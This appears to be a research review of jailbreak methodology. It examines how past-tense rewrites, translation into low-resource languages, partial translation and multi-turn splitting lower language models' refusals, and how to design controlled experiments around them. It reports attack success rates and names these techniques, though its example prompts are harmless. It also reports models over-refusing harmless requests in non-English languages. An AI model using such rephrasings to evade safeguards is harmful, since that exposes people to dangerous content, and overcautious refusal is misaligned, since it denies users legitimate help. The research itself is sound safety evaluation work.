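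Batching effects this small cannot explain most published results. Among 370 seeds, a rate of 0.16 percent would change fewer than one label on average, and the highest rate, 2.39 percent, would change about nine. GPT-4o-mini's labels for English and Chinese differed on 26 seeds. Batching matters more for comparisons with only a few discordant pairs, such as the one in Zhou and colleagues' study with six.

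Running the two arms separately is riskier, because a provider might update the model or its safety filters in between. The experimenter can avoid this by sending both versions of each seed close together and in random order, so any change in the system affects the two arms about equally.

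## Does the past tense itself lower refusals?

The best-known experiment on a single surface factor is Andriushchenko and Flammarion's study of the past tense. They took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection covering ten categories of harm, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each one as a past-tense question. They tested the rewrites on eight chat models released by mid-2024, and later on o1-mini and o1-preview, two early OpenAI models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Each request got up to 20 rewrites, and the attack counted as a success if any of them drew an unsafe answer. Both the rewriting model and the model under test ran at temperature 1, so chance affected the wording of the prompts as well as the answers.

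### One attempt or twenty

GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 1 percent of the direct requests. When the requests were rephrased as past-tense questions, the rate was 57 percent after one attempt and 88 percent after 20. The paper's abstract reports the rise from 1 to 88 percent, but the like-for-like comparison is between 1 and 57 percent, because both rates come from one attempt per request. This assumes that Andriushchenko and Flammarion sent each direct request once, which they imply but do not state.

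A gap of 56 points is too large to be due to chance. At least 56 of the 100 seeds must have changed from safe to unsafe, and at most one can have changed the other way. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 46 to 66 points.

A fair comparison with the 88 percent would also allow 20 attempts at each direct request. If GPT-4o had a 1 percent chance of answering unsafely on each attempt, about 18 percent of the direct requests would succeed at least once in 20 attempts, so most of the effect would remain. Repetition can raise the success rate more on other models, as it did on Llama 2 in Chouldechova and colleagues' experiment. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found the same at a common default temperature in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. With 100 attempts per request, half of 50 unchanged requests drew at least one unsafe answer, according to a Qwen 3 judge.

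The size of the past-tense effect also depends on the judge. The 88 percent comes from GPT-4, which graded each answer against the original harmful request. The figure was 65 percent when the judge was Llama 3 70B, which was instructed to count an answer as unsafe only if it gave harmful and specific details. It was 73 percent with a program that looks for stock phrases of refusal, but that program also counted 13 percent of the direct requests as successes. The rise for GPT-4o is therefore 87 points with GPT-4 as the judge, 64 with Llama 3 70B and 60 with the program.

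### The future tense as a comparison

To test whether the past tense itself lowers refusals, Andriushchenko and Flammarion repeated the experiment with questions in the future tense. The table shows the percentage of requests that got at least one unsafe answer. Each request had 20 attempts in each tense, so the two tenses can be compared with each other but not with the direct requests.

| Model | Direct (GPT-4 judge) | Future (GPT-4 judge) | Past (GPT-4 judge) | Future (Llama 3 judge) | Past (Llama 3 judge) |
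|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 11 | 27 | 6 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 5 | 53 | 1 | 25 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 25 | 74 | 12 | 47 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 59 | 74 | 45 | 51 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 6 | 39 | 82 | 21 | 41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 42 | 83 | 25 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 61 | 88 | 47 | 65 |
| R2D2 | 23 | 94 | 98 | 65 | 56 |
| o1-mini | 3 | 45 | 84 | 28 | 50 |
| o1-preview | 2 | 56 | 78 | 42 | 50 |

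The results differ a great deal between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rarely gave unsafe answers to future-tense questions, so what the two kinds of question share explains little of its 53 percent rate for the past tense. For Gemma 2 9B, the future tense produced a 59-point increase, compared with 74 points for the past tense, so most of the effect does not require the past tense. R2D2, an open model with extra training against one automated attack, had a higher rate for the future tense than for the past, according to both the Llama 3 judge and the refusal-phrase program.

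### Where the rewrites worked best

For most of the eight chat models, the past-tense rewrites succeeded on nearly every request about malware and hacking, economic harm, fraud, and government decisions. They succeeded less often on harassment, disinformation, and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests in these three categories contain more conspicuous words, and that these words alone often trigger a refusal.

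Another possible explanation is that requests about harassment or disinformation often ask for a finished text, such as a message or an article, while a question about how people did something in the past does not. A model could answer that question fully and still not produce the text the judge was looking for. Similarly, Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed that the rewrites sometimes failed on very specific requests, such as one for a poem glorifying a particular event, and usually worked when the request needed only general knowledge. Each category has only about ten requests, though, so a single answer moves its rate by about 10 percentage points.

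The GPT-4 judge scored 84 percent of requests as successes for o1-mini and 78 percent for o1-preview, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion caution that many of these answers were "dual-use" or less useful to an attacker. Some gave general information on how to write an article instead of writing it, and some left out the detailed recipe. They conclude that reasoning made the answers less informative but did not make refusals much more common.

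OpenAI had also put an input filter in front of these two models. The filter blocked an average of 78 percent of the direct requests and 27 percent of the past-tense ones. Blocked requests never reached the models, so part of the difference in unsafe answers between the two kinds of request may come from the filter rather than from the models' training to refuse.

### What changed along with the tense

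The instruction to GPT-3.5 Turbo asked for a question in the past tense, gave three examples and invited the model to be creative, so the rewrites changed several things at once. The table shows a harmless example, in which "Write me a wedding toast" becomes "How did people write wedding toasts in the 2010s?"

| Change | In the example | Would a future-tense question change it too? |
|---|---|---|
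| A command becomes a question | "Write" becomes "How did...?" | Yes |
| Unnamed people replace the user | "Me" becomes "people" | Probably |
| An account of a method replaces a finished text | The user no longer asks for a toast | Probably |
| The request acquires a period | "In the 2010s" | Yes, but a different one |
| The apparent purpose changes | From giving a toast to learning about toasts | Partly |

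The third change does not affect every seed. A request for instructions can remain a request about a method, but in one of the three examples, a request for a social media post became a question about how people had encouraged the behaviour in question.

A future-tense rewrite ("How will people write wedding toasts?") is also a question and probably also concerns unnamed people, so subtracting the future-tense rate from the past-tense rate removes much of the effect of these changes. The exact amount is hard to check because the appendix table that should give the instruction for the future-tense rewrites repeats the past-tense instruction.

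A question in the future tense may suggest that someone is planning the act, which gives a model more reason to refuse. It also invites speculation, whereas a question about the past has documented answers. A model that complied equally readily with both might therefore give fewer specific details about the future, and a judge looking for such details would score those answers as safer. The gap of 48 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet could come from the past tense lowering refusals, the future tense raising them, or both. The experiment lacks a present-tense version, such as "How do people write wedding toasts?", which could help separate these effects.

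### Adding a present-tense question

Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, added that arm. They point out that the earlier study changed grammatical mood (command or question) and tense at the same time. They had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite each of the same 100 harmful commands in seven new versions, including questions in the present, past and future tense and a hypothetical in the conditional.

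They give detailed results for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model from 2024, and for two versions of Llama 3.1 8B that they trained themselves. One was trained without safety examples, and the other's safety examples were all phrased as commands. The first two columns of figures use one answer per prompt. The last two show the percentage of harmful requests with at least one unsafe answer in ten attempts.

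| Form | Gemma 2: harmful requests answered (%) | Gemma 2: harmless requests refused (%) | Llama, no safety examples (%) | Llama, safety examples as commands (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 0 | 25 | 38 | 0 |
| Present question | 11 | 16 | 69 | 38 |
| Past question | 17 | 17 | 86 | 58 |
| Future question | 12 | 16 | 76 | 40 |
| Conditional | 24 | 8 | 90 | 85 |

In Gemma 2, changing a command to a present-tense question accounts for 11 of the 17 points, and the past tense adds the other 6. The first effect is clearly more than chance, because Gemma answered none of the commands and so all 11 discordant pairs went the same way ($p \approx 0.001$). The second effect is less certain. If exactly six seeds changed, all towards unsafe answers, $p$ would be 0.03, but if seven changed in that direction and one in the other, it would be 0.07.

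Results on the harmless requests, which cover the same topics as the harmful ones, suggest that the two steps also work differently. Gemma refused 25 percent of the harmless commands but only 16 percent of the harmless present-tense questions, so part of the first step's effect is a general drop in refusals. The past tense did not lower refusals of harmless requests any further. Gemma separated harmful from harmless requests slightly less well in past-tense questions ($d'$ = 1.9) than in present-tense ones ($d'$ = 2.2). This would fit an effect of tense that is specific to harmful requests, but the gap comes from a difference of six harmful requests and one harmless one.

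In the Llama results, some of the past tense's effect may come from something other than avoiding the refusals taught by safety training. Even without any safety examples, past-tense questions succeeded 17 points more often than present-tense ones. With safety examples phrased as commands, the gap was 20 points. Perhaps past-tense questions are easier to answer in a way that the judge, the WildGuard classifier, labels harmful.

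Klerings and colleagues tested 16 models, including the open 2025 models Gemma 3, Olmo 3 and Apertus. They report that turning commands into questions raised the success rate and that moving from the present to the past tense raised it further. But the conditional was the most effective form for every model, raising the success rate over ten attempts by between 15 points (Tulu 3 70B) and 71 points (Apertus 8B).

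Phrasing a request as a question does not lower refusals in every experiment, however. Zhou and colleagues' indirect questions barely changed GPT-4o's unsafe rate, whereas in another study a single past-tense rewrite raised it to 57 percent. The two studies used different requests, judges and settings, so the contrast is only suggestive.

No one appears to have published a re-test of the past-tense rewrite on the leading chat models of 2026. *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of requests about crimes under US law, includes past-tense rewrites, but the newest OpenAI models it covers are o1 and o3-mini. Its rewrites may either change the tense or ask how people would have done the task in the past, so it has several of the same confounds. Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *PAST2HARM*, found the past tense more effective than the future tense on recent image generators, but combined the past tense with other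 historical cues and repeated attempts.

### A design that separates the factors

Klerings and colleagues did not vary the person or the deliverable separately. A factorial design could do so, with two levels for each of four factors: tense, command or question, person, and deliverable. This gives 16 versions of every seed. Here they are for the wedding toast:

| Form | Person | Deliverable | Present | Past |
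|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | People like the user | Text | Tell me word for word what toast people like me give at weddings. | Tell me word for word what toast people like me gave at weddings. |
| Command | People like the user | Method | Tell me how people like me write wedding toasts. | Tell me how people like me wrote wedding toasts. |
| Command | People in general | Text | Tell me word for word what toast people give at weddings. | Tell me word for word what toast people gave at weddings. |
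| Command | People in general | Method | Tell me how people write wedding toasts. | Tell me how people wrote wedding toasts. |
| Question | People like the user | Text | What toast do people like me give at weddings, word for word? | What toast did people like me give at weddings, word for word? |
| Question | People like the user | Method | How do people like me write wedding toasts? | How did people like me write wedding toasts? |
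| Question | People in general | Text | What toast do people give at weddings, word for word? | What toast did people give at weddings, word for word? |
| Question | People in general | Method | How do people write wedding toasts? | How did people write wedding toasts? |

The phrase "people like me" is slightly awkward, but without it, "How did I write a wedding toast?" would ask about the user's own past, which a model cannot know. The command "Write me a wedding toast" has no past-tense form, so it stays outside the grid, for comparison with earlier studies.

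The two sentences in each row differ only in tense. The clearest single contrast is "How do people write wedding toasts?" against "How did people write wedding toasts?" To estimate the average effect of tense, let $R$ be the unsafe rate for a version and average the differences across the eight rows:

$$\hat\tau_{\text{tense}} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{\text{rows}} \bigl(R_{\text{past}} - R_{\text{present}}\bigr).$$

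The experimenter calculates the averages for the other three factors the same way. For example, to estimate the effect of turning a command into a question, the experimenter subtracts the rate for each command from the rate for the matching question.

Averaging also makes the estimate more precise. With 100 seeds, an effect of 6 points and 10 discordant pairs, the standard error for a single row would be about 3 points, too large to measure the effect well. Averaging eight rows could reduce it to little more than 1 point, although the reduction would be smaller if the same seeds tended to change in every row.

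The eight differences should also appear separately, because tense may matter in some rows and not in others. If the past tense raised the unsafe rate by 20 points for requests about methods but had no effect on requests for texts, the average of 10 points would hide that difference. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to expect such variation. It tested a persuasion technique in which someone makes a large request and then a smaller one. Across six models, the larger request raised compliance by 20.5 points when the smaller one asked only for a verdict, but lowered it by 11.7 points when the smaller one asked for something operational. The study presents these results as evidence only of the direction of the effects, because it drew a single answer for each combination.

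Even the clearest pair does not fully isolate grammar, because changing the tense can also change the period in question. "How did people write wedding toasts?" may be read as a question about eighteenth-century customs. Adding "this year" to the present-tense version and "last year" to the past-tense one would keep the periods close together. A third version about the distant past would then show whether historical distance matters. If only distant periods lowered refusals, the cause would be what the question is about, not its tense.

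### A legitimate question about history

Andriushchenko and Flammarion believe their result occurs mainly because past-tense requests differ from the examples used to teach models to refuse. As evidence, they show that adding past-tense examples to the training of GPT-3.5 Turbo can remove the effect. They suggest the future tense may have a weaker effect because the training examples include more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or because models treat questions about history as more benign.

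If the second explanation is right, some of the drop in refusals could be what developers want, and this is the strongest objection to calling the effect a failure. A historical question is a different request, and often a legitimate one. Historians, journalists and fraud investigators all need to know how people committed crimes, and a useful answer may contain nothing that would help someone commit another.

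The o1 results fit this view. Summaries of the models' reasoning often included both a note that a past-tense request might be harmful and a decision to answer because the question was historical. The many dual-use answers also fit, since they would suit a historian better than an attacker.

But it cannot explain everything. The judges compared each answer with the original harmful request. The Llama 3 judge required specific harmful details and still counted the attack on GPT-4o as successful for 65 percent of requests. The examples that guided the rewriting also set the acts in the recent past, so the methods would often still work. In many cases, then, GPT-4o may have been right to answer but wrong to include so much usable detail.

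To distinguish these cases, a judge would have to score each answer separately on how well it answers the historical question and how much usable help it gives with the original request. An answer that scores high on the first and low on the second is a good historical answer. If an answer scores high on both, the experimenter can ask for an overview of the same events without operational detail. If that overview answers the historical question just as well, the operational detail in the first answer was unnecessary and counts as a safety failure, even though answering the question was reasonable.

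## Does the language itself lower refusals?

Language looks like a cleaner factor to test than tense, because a good translation preserves the request, while rewording a command as a past-tense question often changes it. In the first experiments, translating a harmful request could turn an almost certain refusal into an even chance of an answer. In later work, the size and even the direction of the effect differed between models, and some of it came from translation errors.

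### The first translation experiments

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to put 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection, into 12 languages. They sent every version to GPT-4 once, translated the answers back into English and sorted them by hand. The table shows the resulting percentages for English and eight of the other languages. The last four are low-resource languages, which have little text available for training.

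| Language | On-topic answer | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 |
| Italian | 0.6 | 99.2 | 0.2 |
| Chinese | 2.7 | 96.0 | 1.4 |
| Hindi | 6.5 | 91.9 | 1.5 |
| Bengali | 13.3 | 80.8 | 6.0 |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1 | 45.2 | 11.7 |
| Zulu | 53.1 | 17.1 | 29.8 |
| Hmong | 28.9 | 4.6 | 66.5 |
| Guarani | 16.0 | 18.3 | 65.8 |

The paper's best-known figure, 79 percent, is the share of requests that got an on-topic answer in at least one of the four low-resource languages. Each request therefore had four attempts in translation but only one in English. The fairest comparison is 1 percent in English against 53 percent in Zulu, which is still a large difference.

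If success in one language had been unrelated to success in the others, about 84 percent of the requests would have succeeded in at least one of the four. The observed figure was close, at 79 percent, so a request's success in Zulu did little to predict its success in Hmong. The outcome seems to have depended in large part on the particular combination of request and language, including perhaps how Google Translate rendered the request.

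GPT-4 hardly ever refused in Hmong, but two thirds of its Hmong answers were unclear. Often it only named the language or translated the request into English. Sometimes it misread the request, for example by taking "script" to mean a play. Yong and colleagues did not investigate whether bad translations or GPT-4's weak grasp of the languages caused these answers.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, used better translations. They built MultiJail, a collection of 315 harmful requests in English and nine other languages. Native speakers wrote the translations and a second group checked a sample, with a target pass rate above 97 percent. The study grouped the nine languages by their share of a large web crawl: high-resource (Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese), medium-resource (Arabic, Korean and Thai) and low-resource (Bengali, Swahili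 and Javanese). The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4 judged unsafe after they were machine-translated into English.

| Model | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.63 | 4.34 | 11.32 | 14.92 |
| GPT-4 | 0.95 | 3.60 | 4.13 | 10.16 |

Deng and colleagues conclude that speakers of low-resource languages are about three times as likely to encounter harmful content as speakers of high-resource ones. Each group has only three languages, so a single language can create a trend. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the difference depends heavily on Bengali, where the rate of harmful content was 28.25 percent. Swahili and Javanese, the other two low-resource languages, averaged 8.3 percent, which is below the average for the medium-resource languages.

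The trend also largely disappeared when Deng and colleagues put a well-known English jailbreak in front of each translated request. GPT-4's unsafe rate was then 28.25 percent in English and averaged 40.71 percent in the other languages, with much less difference between the three groups. They suggest that the jailbreak influenced the model's decision so strongly that the language had little further effect.

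Both teams blamed safety training that concentrates on English, but neither varied the training. Yong and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment shows how the attack works but not why. An unsafe rate for each language cannot identify the cause, because a weak model, a hard set of requests and a bad translation can all raise it.

### A model with a term for each explanation

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, used MultiJail to separate these explanations. Their method comes from item response theory, which educational testers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here the student is a language model, the question is a harmful request, and a correct answer is a safe one.

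The simplest version needs two numbers. The robustness of model $j$ is $\theta_j$, and the difficulty of request $i$, meaning how hard it is to answer safely, is $\beta_i$. The chance of a safe answer is $\sigma(\theta_j - \beta_i)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability. If robustness equals difficulty, the chance is 50 percent. Zhang and colleagues add four more terms:

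$$P(\text{safe}_{ijL}) = \sigma\bigl(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\bigr).$$

- $\alpha_i$ is how sharply request $i$ separates robust models from weak ones.
- $\delta_{jL}$ is how much more robust model $j$ is in language $L$ than in English. It is negative if the model is weaker in $L$.
- $\gamma_L$ is the general difficulty of language $L$, which applies to every request and every model.
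- $\tau_{iL}$ is the extra difficulty of request $i$ in language $L$, beyond what the other terms explain.

In English, $\delta$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are zero by definition, so they measure departures from English.

For example, suppose a model has $\theta = 2$ and receives three requests, A, B and C, each with $\beta = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$. In English, the chance of a safe answer to each is $\sigma(2)$, or 88 percent. In Bengali, let $\delta = -0.3$ and $\gamma = 0.2$. If A and B have no specific gap, the number inside the brackets is $(2 - 0.3) - (0 + 0.2) = 1.5$, and the chance of a safe answer is 82 percent. If C has a specific gap of $\tau = 1$, the number is 0.5 and the chance is 62 percent. For C, the number inside the brackets therefore drops by 1.5 from English to Bengali, with 0.3 due to the model's weakness in Bengali, 0.2 to the general difficulty of Bengali and 1 to the specific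 gap.

The answers alone cannot establish this split. Suppose $\gamma$ were 1.2 instead of 0.2, and every $\tau$ were lower by 1, so that A and B had gaps of −1 and C had none. All three probabilities would stay the same, but Bengali would be much harder than English with A and B as the exceptions, instead of slightly harder with C as the exception.

To choose between the two versions, the analyst needs anchors, which are requests with no specific gap in any language. If A and B are anchors, their $\tau$ must be zero, so only the first version remains.

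Anchors do not determine the division between $\delta$ and $\gamma$. Setting $\delta$ to 0 and $\gamma$ to 0.5 would also leave the example unchanged, and an analyst could make the same shift between them for every model at once. The division depends only on the assumptions built into the fitting. In Zhang and colleagues' estimates, $\delta$ averages −0.26 outside English, so some of the weakness that models share is attributed to the individual models instead of the language.

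Nobody knows in advance which requests have no gap, so Zhang and colleagues chose anchors from the data. They first removed requests that almost always or almost never got safe answers. They then compared how each remaining request behaved in English and in every other language, and kept the 40 with the smallest average difference as anchors. The fitting holds $\tau$ close to zero for the anchors. For the other requests, it pulls $\tau$ towards zero unless the answers support a larger value.

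This procedure is a heuristic, and partly circular because it compares difficulty across languages before the anchors have put them on a common scale. Zhang and colleagues tested it on simulated answers with known gaps. Only 4 percent of the chosen anchors had a gap when half the requests did, equally often in each direction. That rose to 60 percent, worse than choosing at random, when all the gaps made requests harder outside English. Using such anchors would make a problem with particular requests look like a general difficulty of the language.

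A third simulation used the mix of gaps estimated from the real data. When half the requests had a gap, 27 percent of the anchors did too. The estimated mix itself depends on the anchors, so Zhang and colleagues treat this result as a consistency check rather than independent validation.

### Models that are least safe in English

Zhang and colleagues collected ten answers to each of MultiJail's 3,150 prompts from 61 model configurations and had GPT-5.2 judge the resulting answers, about 1.9 million. The configurations were 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, each run at up to four sampling settings. Most of the models were small or fast ones released in 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and none is among the leading systems of late 2026.

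Some models still followed the older pattern. OpenAI's, for example, often had their highest unsafe rate in Swahili or Javanese. But 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English, including all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four configurations of DeepSeek's model and two of the five Claude configurations.

The figure of 22 overstates the evidence, because a model tested at four temperatures behaves much the same at each one. In a separate analysis with a single setting per model, 6 of the 16 models were least safe in English. Grok and DeepSeek account for most of these, so the reversal is better described as a trait of a few model families than as a tendency of a third of all models.

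Language has a large effect in Grok. Across all its configurations, the unsafe rate was 22.0 percent in English and 12.3 percent in Bengali. For the versions that do not write out their reasoning before answering, the rates were 35.4 percent in English and 18.8 percent in Bengali.

Grok might look safer in Bengali only because it failed to understand the requests. To test this, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to flag answers showing that Grok could not read the prompt. It flagged 2.2 percent of answers across Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and 4 percent of those in Javanese alone. With these answers and blocked requests removed, Grok's unsafe rate was 22.3 percent in English, 16.1 in Javanese, 15.0 in Swahili and 12.5 in Bengali.

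The audit counted any answer that engaged with a request's content as understanding, so it would miss a model that understood most of the request but not its one crucial word. Zhang and colleagues also read 300 pairs of requests and answers from configurations that were least safe in English. They report detailed help in English and short refusals in the low-resource languages, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

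People wrote MultiJail's requests in English, and the wording may work best in that language, which may explain part of the result. Against this, Zhang and colleagues point to XSafety, a separate collection built with machine translation, on which 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English, the same number as on MultiJail. But the XSafety group included eight fewer Grok configurations and eight more OpenAI ones, so a model's least safe language depends partly on what people ask it.

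### Faulty translations and unfamiliar concepts

The specific gap $\tau$ can help find bad translations, because a fault in one translated request would appear there. Three native speakers rated all 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations in MultiJail on a five-point scale. They rated 40 as poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66, together 11 percent of the translations. The original checks had aimed for fewer than 3 percent.

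Overall, translation quality explained little of the variation in $\tau$. Its correlation with $\tau$ was about −0.10 according to automatic measures of quality, which means quality accounted for about 1 percent of the variation. The correlation was even weaker according to native speakers' ratings.

Even with a correlation this weak, the effect can be large for a few requests. The average gap was 0.58 for translations rated poor or unintelligible and 0.13 for those rated good or excellent. Zhang and colleagues found six severe mistranslations among the 50 largest gaps in the three languages, compared with the two they would have expected by chance.

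A translation into Bengali turned a request about stealing a car into a question about warming one up, yet the judge labelled 57 percent of the answers unsafe. Either the models guessed the original meaning, or the judge mislabelled harmless answers. In both cases, the result is weak evidence of how safely models handle Bengali.

The same request had a large gap in seven of the nine other languages, so it may have depended on an English idiom that translates badly. The request also distorts a broader finding by Zhang and colleagues, who report that the largest gaps cluster in physical crimes. Theft ranks highest, with an average of 4.0 across its 18 entries in the 100 largest gaps. Without this request's seven largest entries, the average for theft would be about 2.1, roughly the same as for discrimination, which they cite as an abstract harm with small gaps.

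To look for other causes, the native speakers examined 30 requests with perfect translations and very large gaps. They found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of them. Some of the 12 mentioned things that are foreign to speakers of the language, such as US Social Security numbers. Five also came across differently, for example as less threatening or more formal. So even a perfect translation can be a different request in practice. However, 12 of 30 is hard to interpret without a similar count for well-translated requests with ordinary gaps.

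The gaps appear to be more than noise. Zhang and colleagues hid a fifth of the data and tested how well their model ranked the hidden cases from safest to least safe. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.940 with the specific gaps and 0.888 without them. However, a mistranslation stays in the prompt on every run, so it produces a gap just as stable as one caused by the language model's training.

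### Translating half of a request

If a model refuses less often because it fails to recognize harmful content in another language, translating that content should reduce refusals more than translating the rest of the prompt. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, tested this in a follow-up to their experiment with five forms of each request.

The researchers divided each harmful request into a request part, which states what the model should produce, and an operation part, which contains the harmful content. In a harmless example, "Write a leaflet that can persuade commuters to cycle", the request part is "Write a leaflet" and the operation part is "persuade commuters to cycle". Each part could be in English, Chinese or Spanish, which gives nine combinations. The linking words, such as "that can", stayed in English. The main comparison was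 between translating only the request part and translating only the operation part into the same language.

For 190 harmful requests, the table shows how many percentage points more often each model refused when the request part was translated than when the operation part was.

| Model | Refusals, all in English (%) | Spanish difference | Chinese difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
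| DeepSeek's chat model | 97.4 | 5.3 | −0.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 99.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 88.4 | 13.7 | 2.6 |

Seven of the eight differences are positive, which fits the idea that hiding the harmful content matters most. Only Mistral's Spanish result remained significant after correction for the number of tests, with 28 discordant pairs in one direction and 2 in the other. Zhou and colleagues added Mistral and GPT-5.4-mini after seeing the results for the first two models, so they call this result exploratory.

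Mistral gave unsafe answers to 11.1 percent of the requests in English. The rate barely changed, to 11.6 percent, when the request part (the instruction) was in Spanish, but it doubled to 22.6 percent when the operation part (the harmful content) was in Spanish. Spanish is a high-resource language, so a general shortage of Spanish training text is unlikely to explain the increase.

The comparison matches the number of translated parts but not the amount of translated text. In Chinese, the operation part averaged about 14 characters and the request part about 6, so a model might refuse less simply because more of the prompt is in another language. To rule this out, an experimenter could translate harmless phrases of the same length as the harmful ones.

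Failure to understand is a less likely explanation, at least for Gemini. Zhou and colleagues asked it to restate both parts of each prompt, and it did so correctly for 70 percent of them. Among the requests that Gemini restated correctly in both versions, the differences were 4.6 points for Spanish and 6.0 for Chinese, close to the original 5.3.

The 190 requests are also a selected group. The experiment began with 300, but the automatic checks removed any that they could not divide reliably or that did not clearly keep their meaning in all nine combinations. None of the 45 copyright requests passed, and only 3 of the 20 about chemical and biological harm did. The results apply to requests that keep their meaning when divided in two and partly translated.

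### Too few refusals or too many

A lower refusal rate is only one way a model can get worse in another language. Al Sahili and colleagues gave two small open models from 2024 the same prompts in English and 11 other languages. These included 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, many of which are hard to tell apart.

Llama 3.1 8B refused 97.5 percent of the harmful XSTest prompts in English but 80.6 percent in Bengali and 69.5 percent in Turkish. Its refusal rate on these prompts fell significantly in 9 of the 11 languages, while its rate on the harmless prompts did not change significantly in any language.

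Qwen 2.5 7B refused too many harmless prompts in languages other than English. It refused 6.4 percent of them in English and between 13.0 and 23.7 percent in the other languages, and all 11 increases were significant. Its refusals of harmful prompts stayed fairly stable, so a study that measured only attack success would miss this problem, though it would find one in Llama.

The two models may nevertheless share a weakness, since both got worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. In English, Qwen refused 81.5 percent of harmful prompts and 6.4 percent of harmless ones. Its $d'$, which measures how well it separates the two, was 2.4. In Turkish, it refused 75.1 and 20.6 percent, so its error rate rose more on harmless prompts, and $d'$ fell to 1.5. Llama, by contrast, refused fewer harmful prompts without refusing clearly fewer harmless ones.

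Whether switching from English to another language raises or lowers refusals also depends on the prompt. In Bengali, Llama refused fewer of the plain harmful requests than in English, but it refused 56.7 percent of long adversarial ones, compared with 28.9 percent in English. Al Sahili and colleagues suspect that the models follow elaborate role play less competently in other languages. When the models did answer, their answers were also less harmful outside English, perhaps partly because a length limit cut off more of them.

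None of these comparisons separates the effect of safety training from a model's general weakness in a language. To separate the two, *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared four open models with copies whose ability to refuse had been largely removed. The two versions of each model should be about equally good at Korean, so a difference between their Korean answers comes mainly from the safety behaviour.

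Yoon and colleagues measured how much lower the original model's unsafe rate on MultiJail was than the altered copy's. They also counted how often a judge found the altered copy more helpful on harmless prompts that look suspicious. In most of the five non-English languages, safety training reduced unsafe answers less than in English and reduced helpfulness more. Qwen 3 32B was an exception, losing less helpfulness in several languages than in English, apparently because the safety behaviour was less active in those languages.

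The method assumes that removing refusals does not damage the model's other abilities more in some languages than in others. A separate test of general ability supports this assumption, since the gap between the two versions of the model was similar across languages. But the comparison cannot show why safety training had less effect in a given language.

### What the effect of language still combines

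These designs can separate a fault in one translated request from a shift that affects all requests in a language. They can also separate a model that is weak everywhere from one that is weak in a particular language, and complete failure to read a prompt from refusal. The shift that affects all requests still has several possible sources:

$$\gamma_L = \gamma_L^{\text{comprehension}} + \gamma_L^{\text{safety}} + \gamma_L^{\text{translation}} + \gamma_L^{\text{judge}}.$$

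The first term covers partial misunderstanding, the second a weaker tendency to recognize harm or refuse it, the third the translators' usual style, and the fourth the judge's errors in that language. This breakdown is ours, not part of Zhang and colleagues' model. Because only the sum affects the predictions, we could not work out the size of any one term even with another million answers to the same translations, scored by the same judge. If these influences vary between models, $\delta$ combines them in the same way.

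The judge's term may be large enough to matter. When Zhang and colleagues compared three language-model judges, the average disagreement about whether an answer was safe was 16.0 percent in Javanese and 9.5 percent in English. Human labels would help estimate this term, and benign twins would help estimate the comprehension term. A second set of translations by different people would show how much the results depend on the translators.

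Almost all the non-English prompts in these experiments are also translations from English, which makes it hard to separate the effect of language from the effect of translation. Translating into English as well, starting with requests written by Bengali speakers, would separate the two. If Grok were still less safe in English on those requests, MultiJail's English wording could not be the reason.

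## What changes when a request is encoded, split up or put in an image?

Encoding a request, splitting it across several messages, or putting it in an image preserves its exact text. In principle, these methods produce the cleanest prompt pairs, because nobody has to judge whether both versions mean the same thing.

In practice, encoding a request, splitting it up or putting it in an image also gives the model something extra to process. Comparing the changed version with the plain request therefore combines the effect of the unfamiliar form with the effect of the extra processing.

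| Change | What it adds | A control for the addition |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding the words | A decoding task and instructions for it | The plain request with a harmless decoding task |
| Splitting the message | The model's own replies between the pieces | The same pieces with fixed, neutral replies |
| Printing the words in an image | An image and a reading task | The plain request with a blank image |
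| Dividing the words between text and image | The task of joining them | The whole request in one image |

### One message or several

Broomfield and colleagues tested splitting with 4,136 harmful instructions in six versions each. They took the AdvBench requests and replaced the revealing words with harmless ones according to a key. The model received the key, the disguised instruction, and directions on how to begin the answer and how detailed to make it. The six versions formed three pairs, one for each language the model had to answer in: English (sometimes in a simple letter code), Welsh and Tamil. In each pair, the one-turn version put all the text in a single message, while the other split the same text across several messages, with each entry of the key in its own message.

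The user's words are the same in both versions of each request, so comparing them separates the effect of splitting from that of the disguise. The comparison can't measure the effect of the disguise, because Broomfield and colleagues dropped undisguised requests after they almost never succeeded in early trials.

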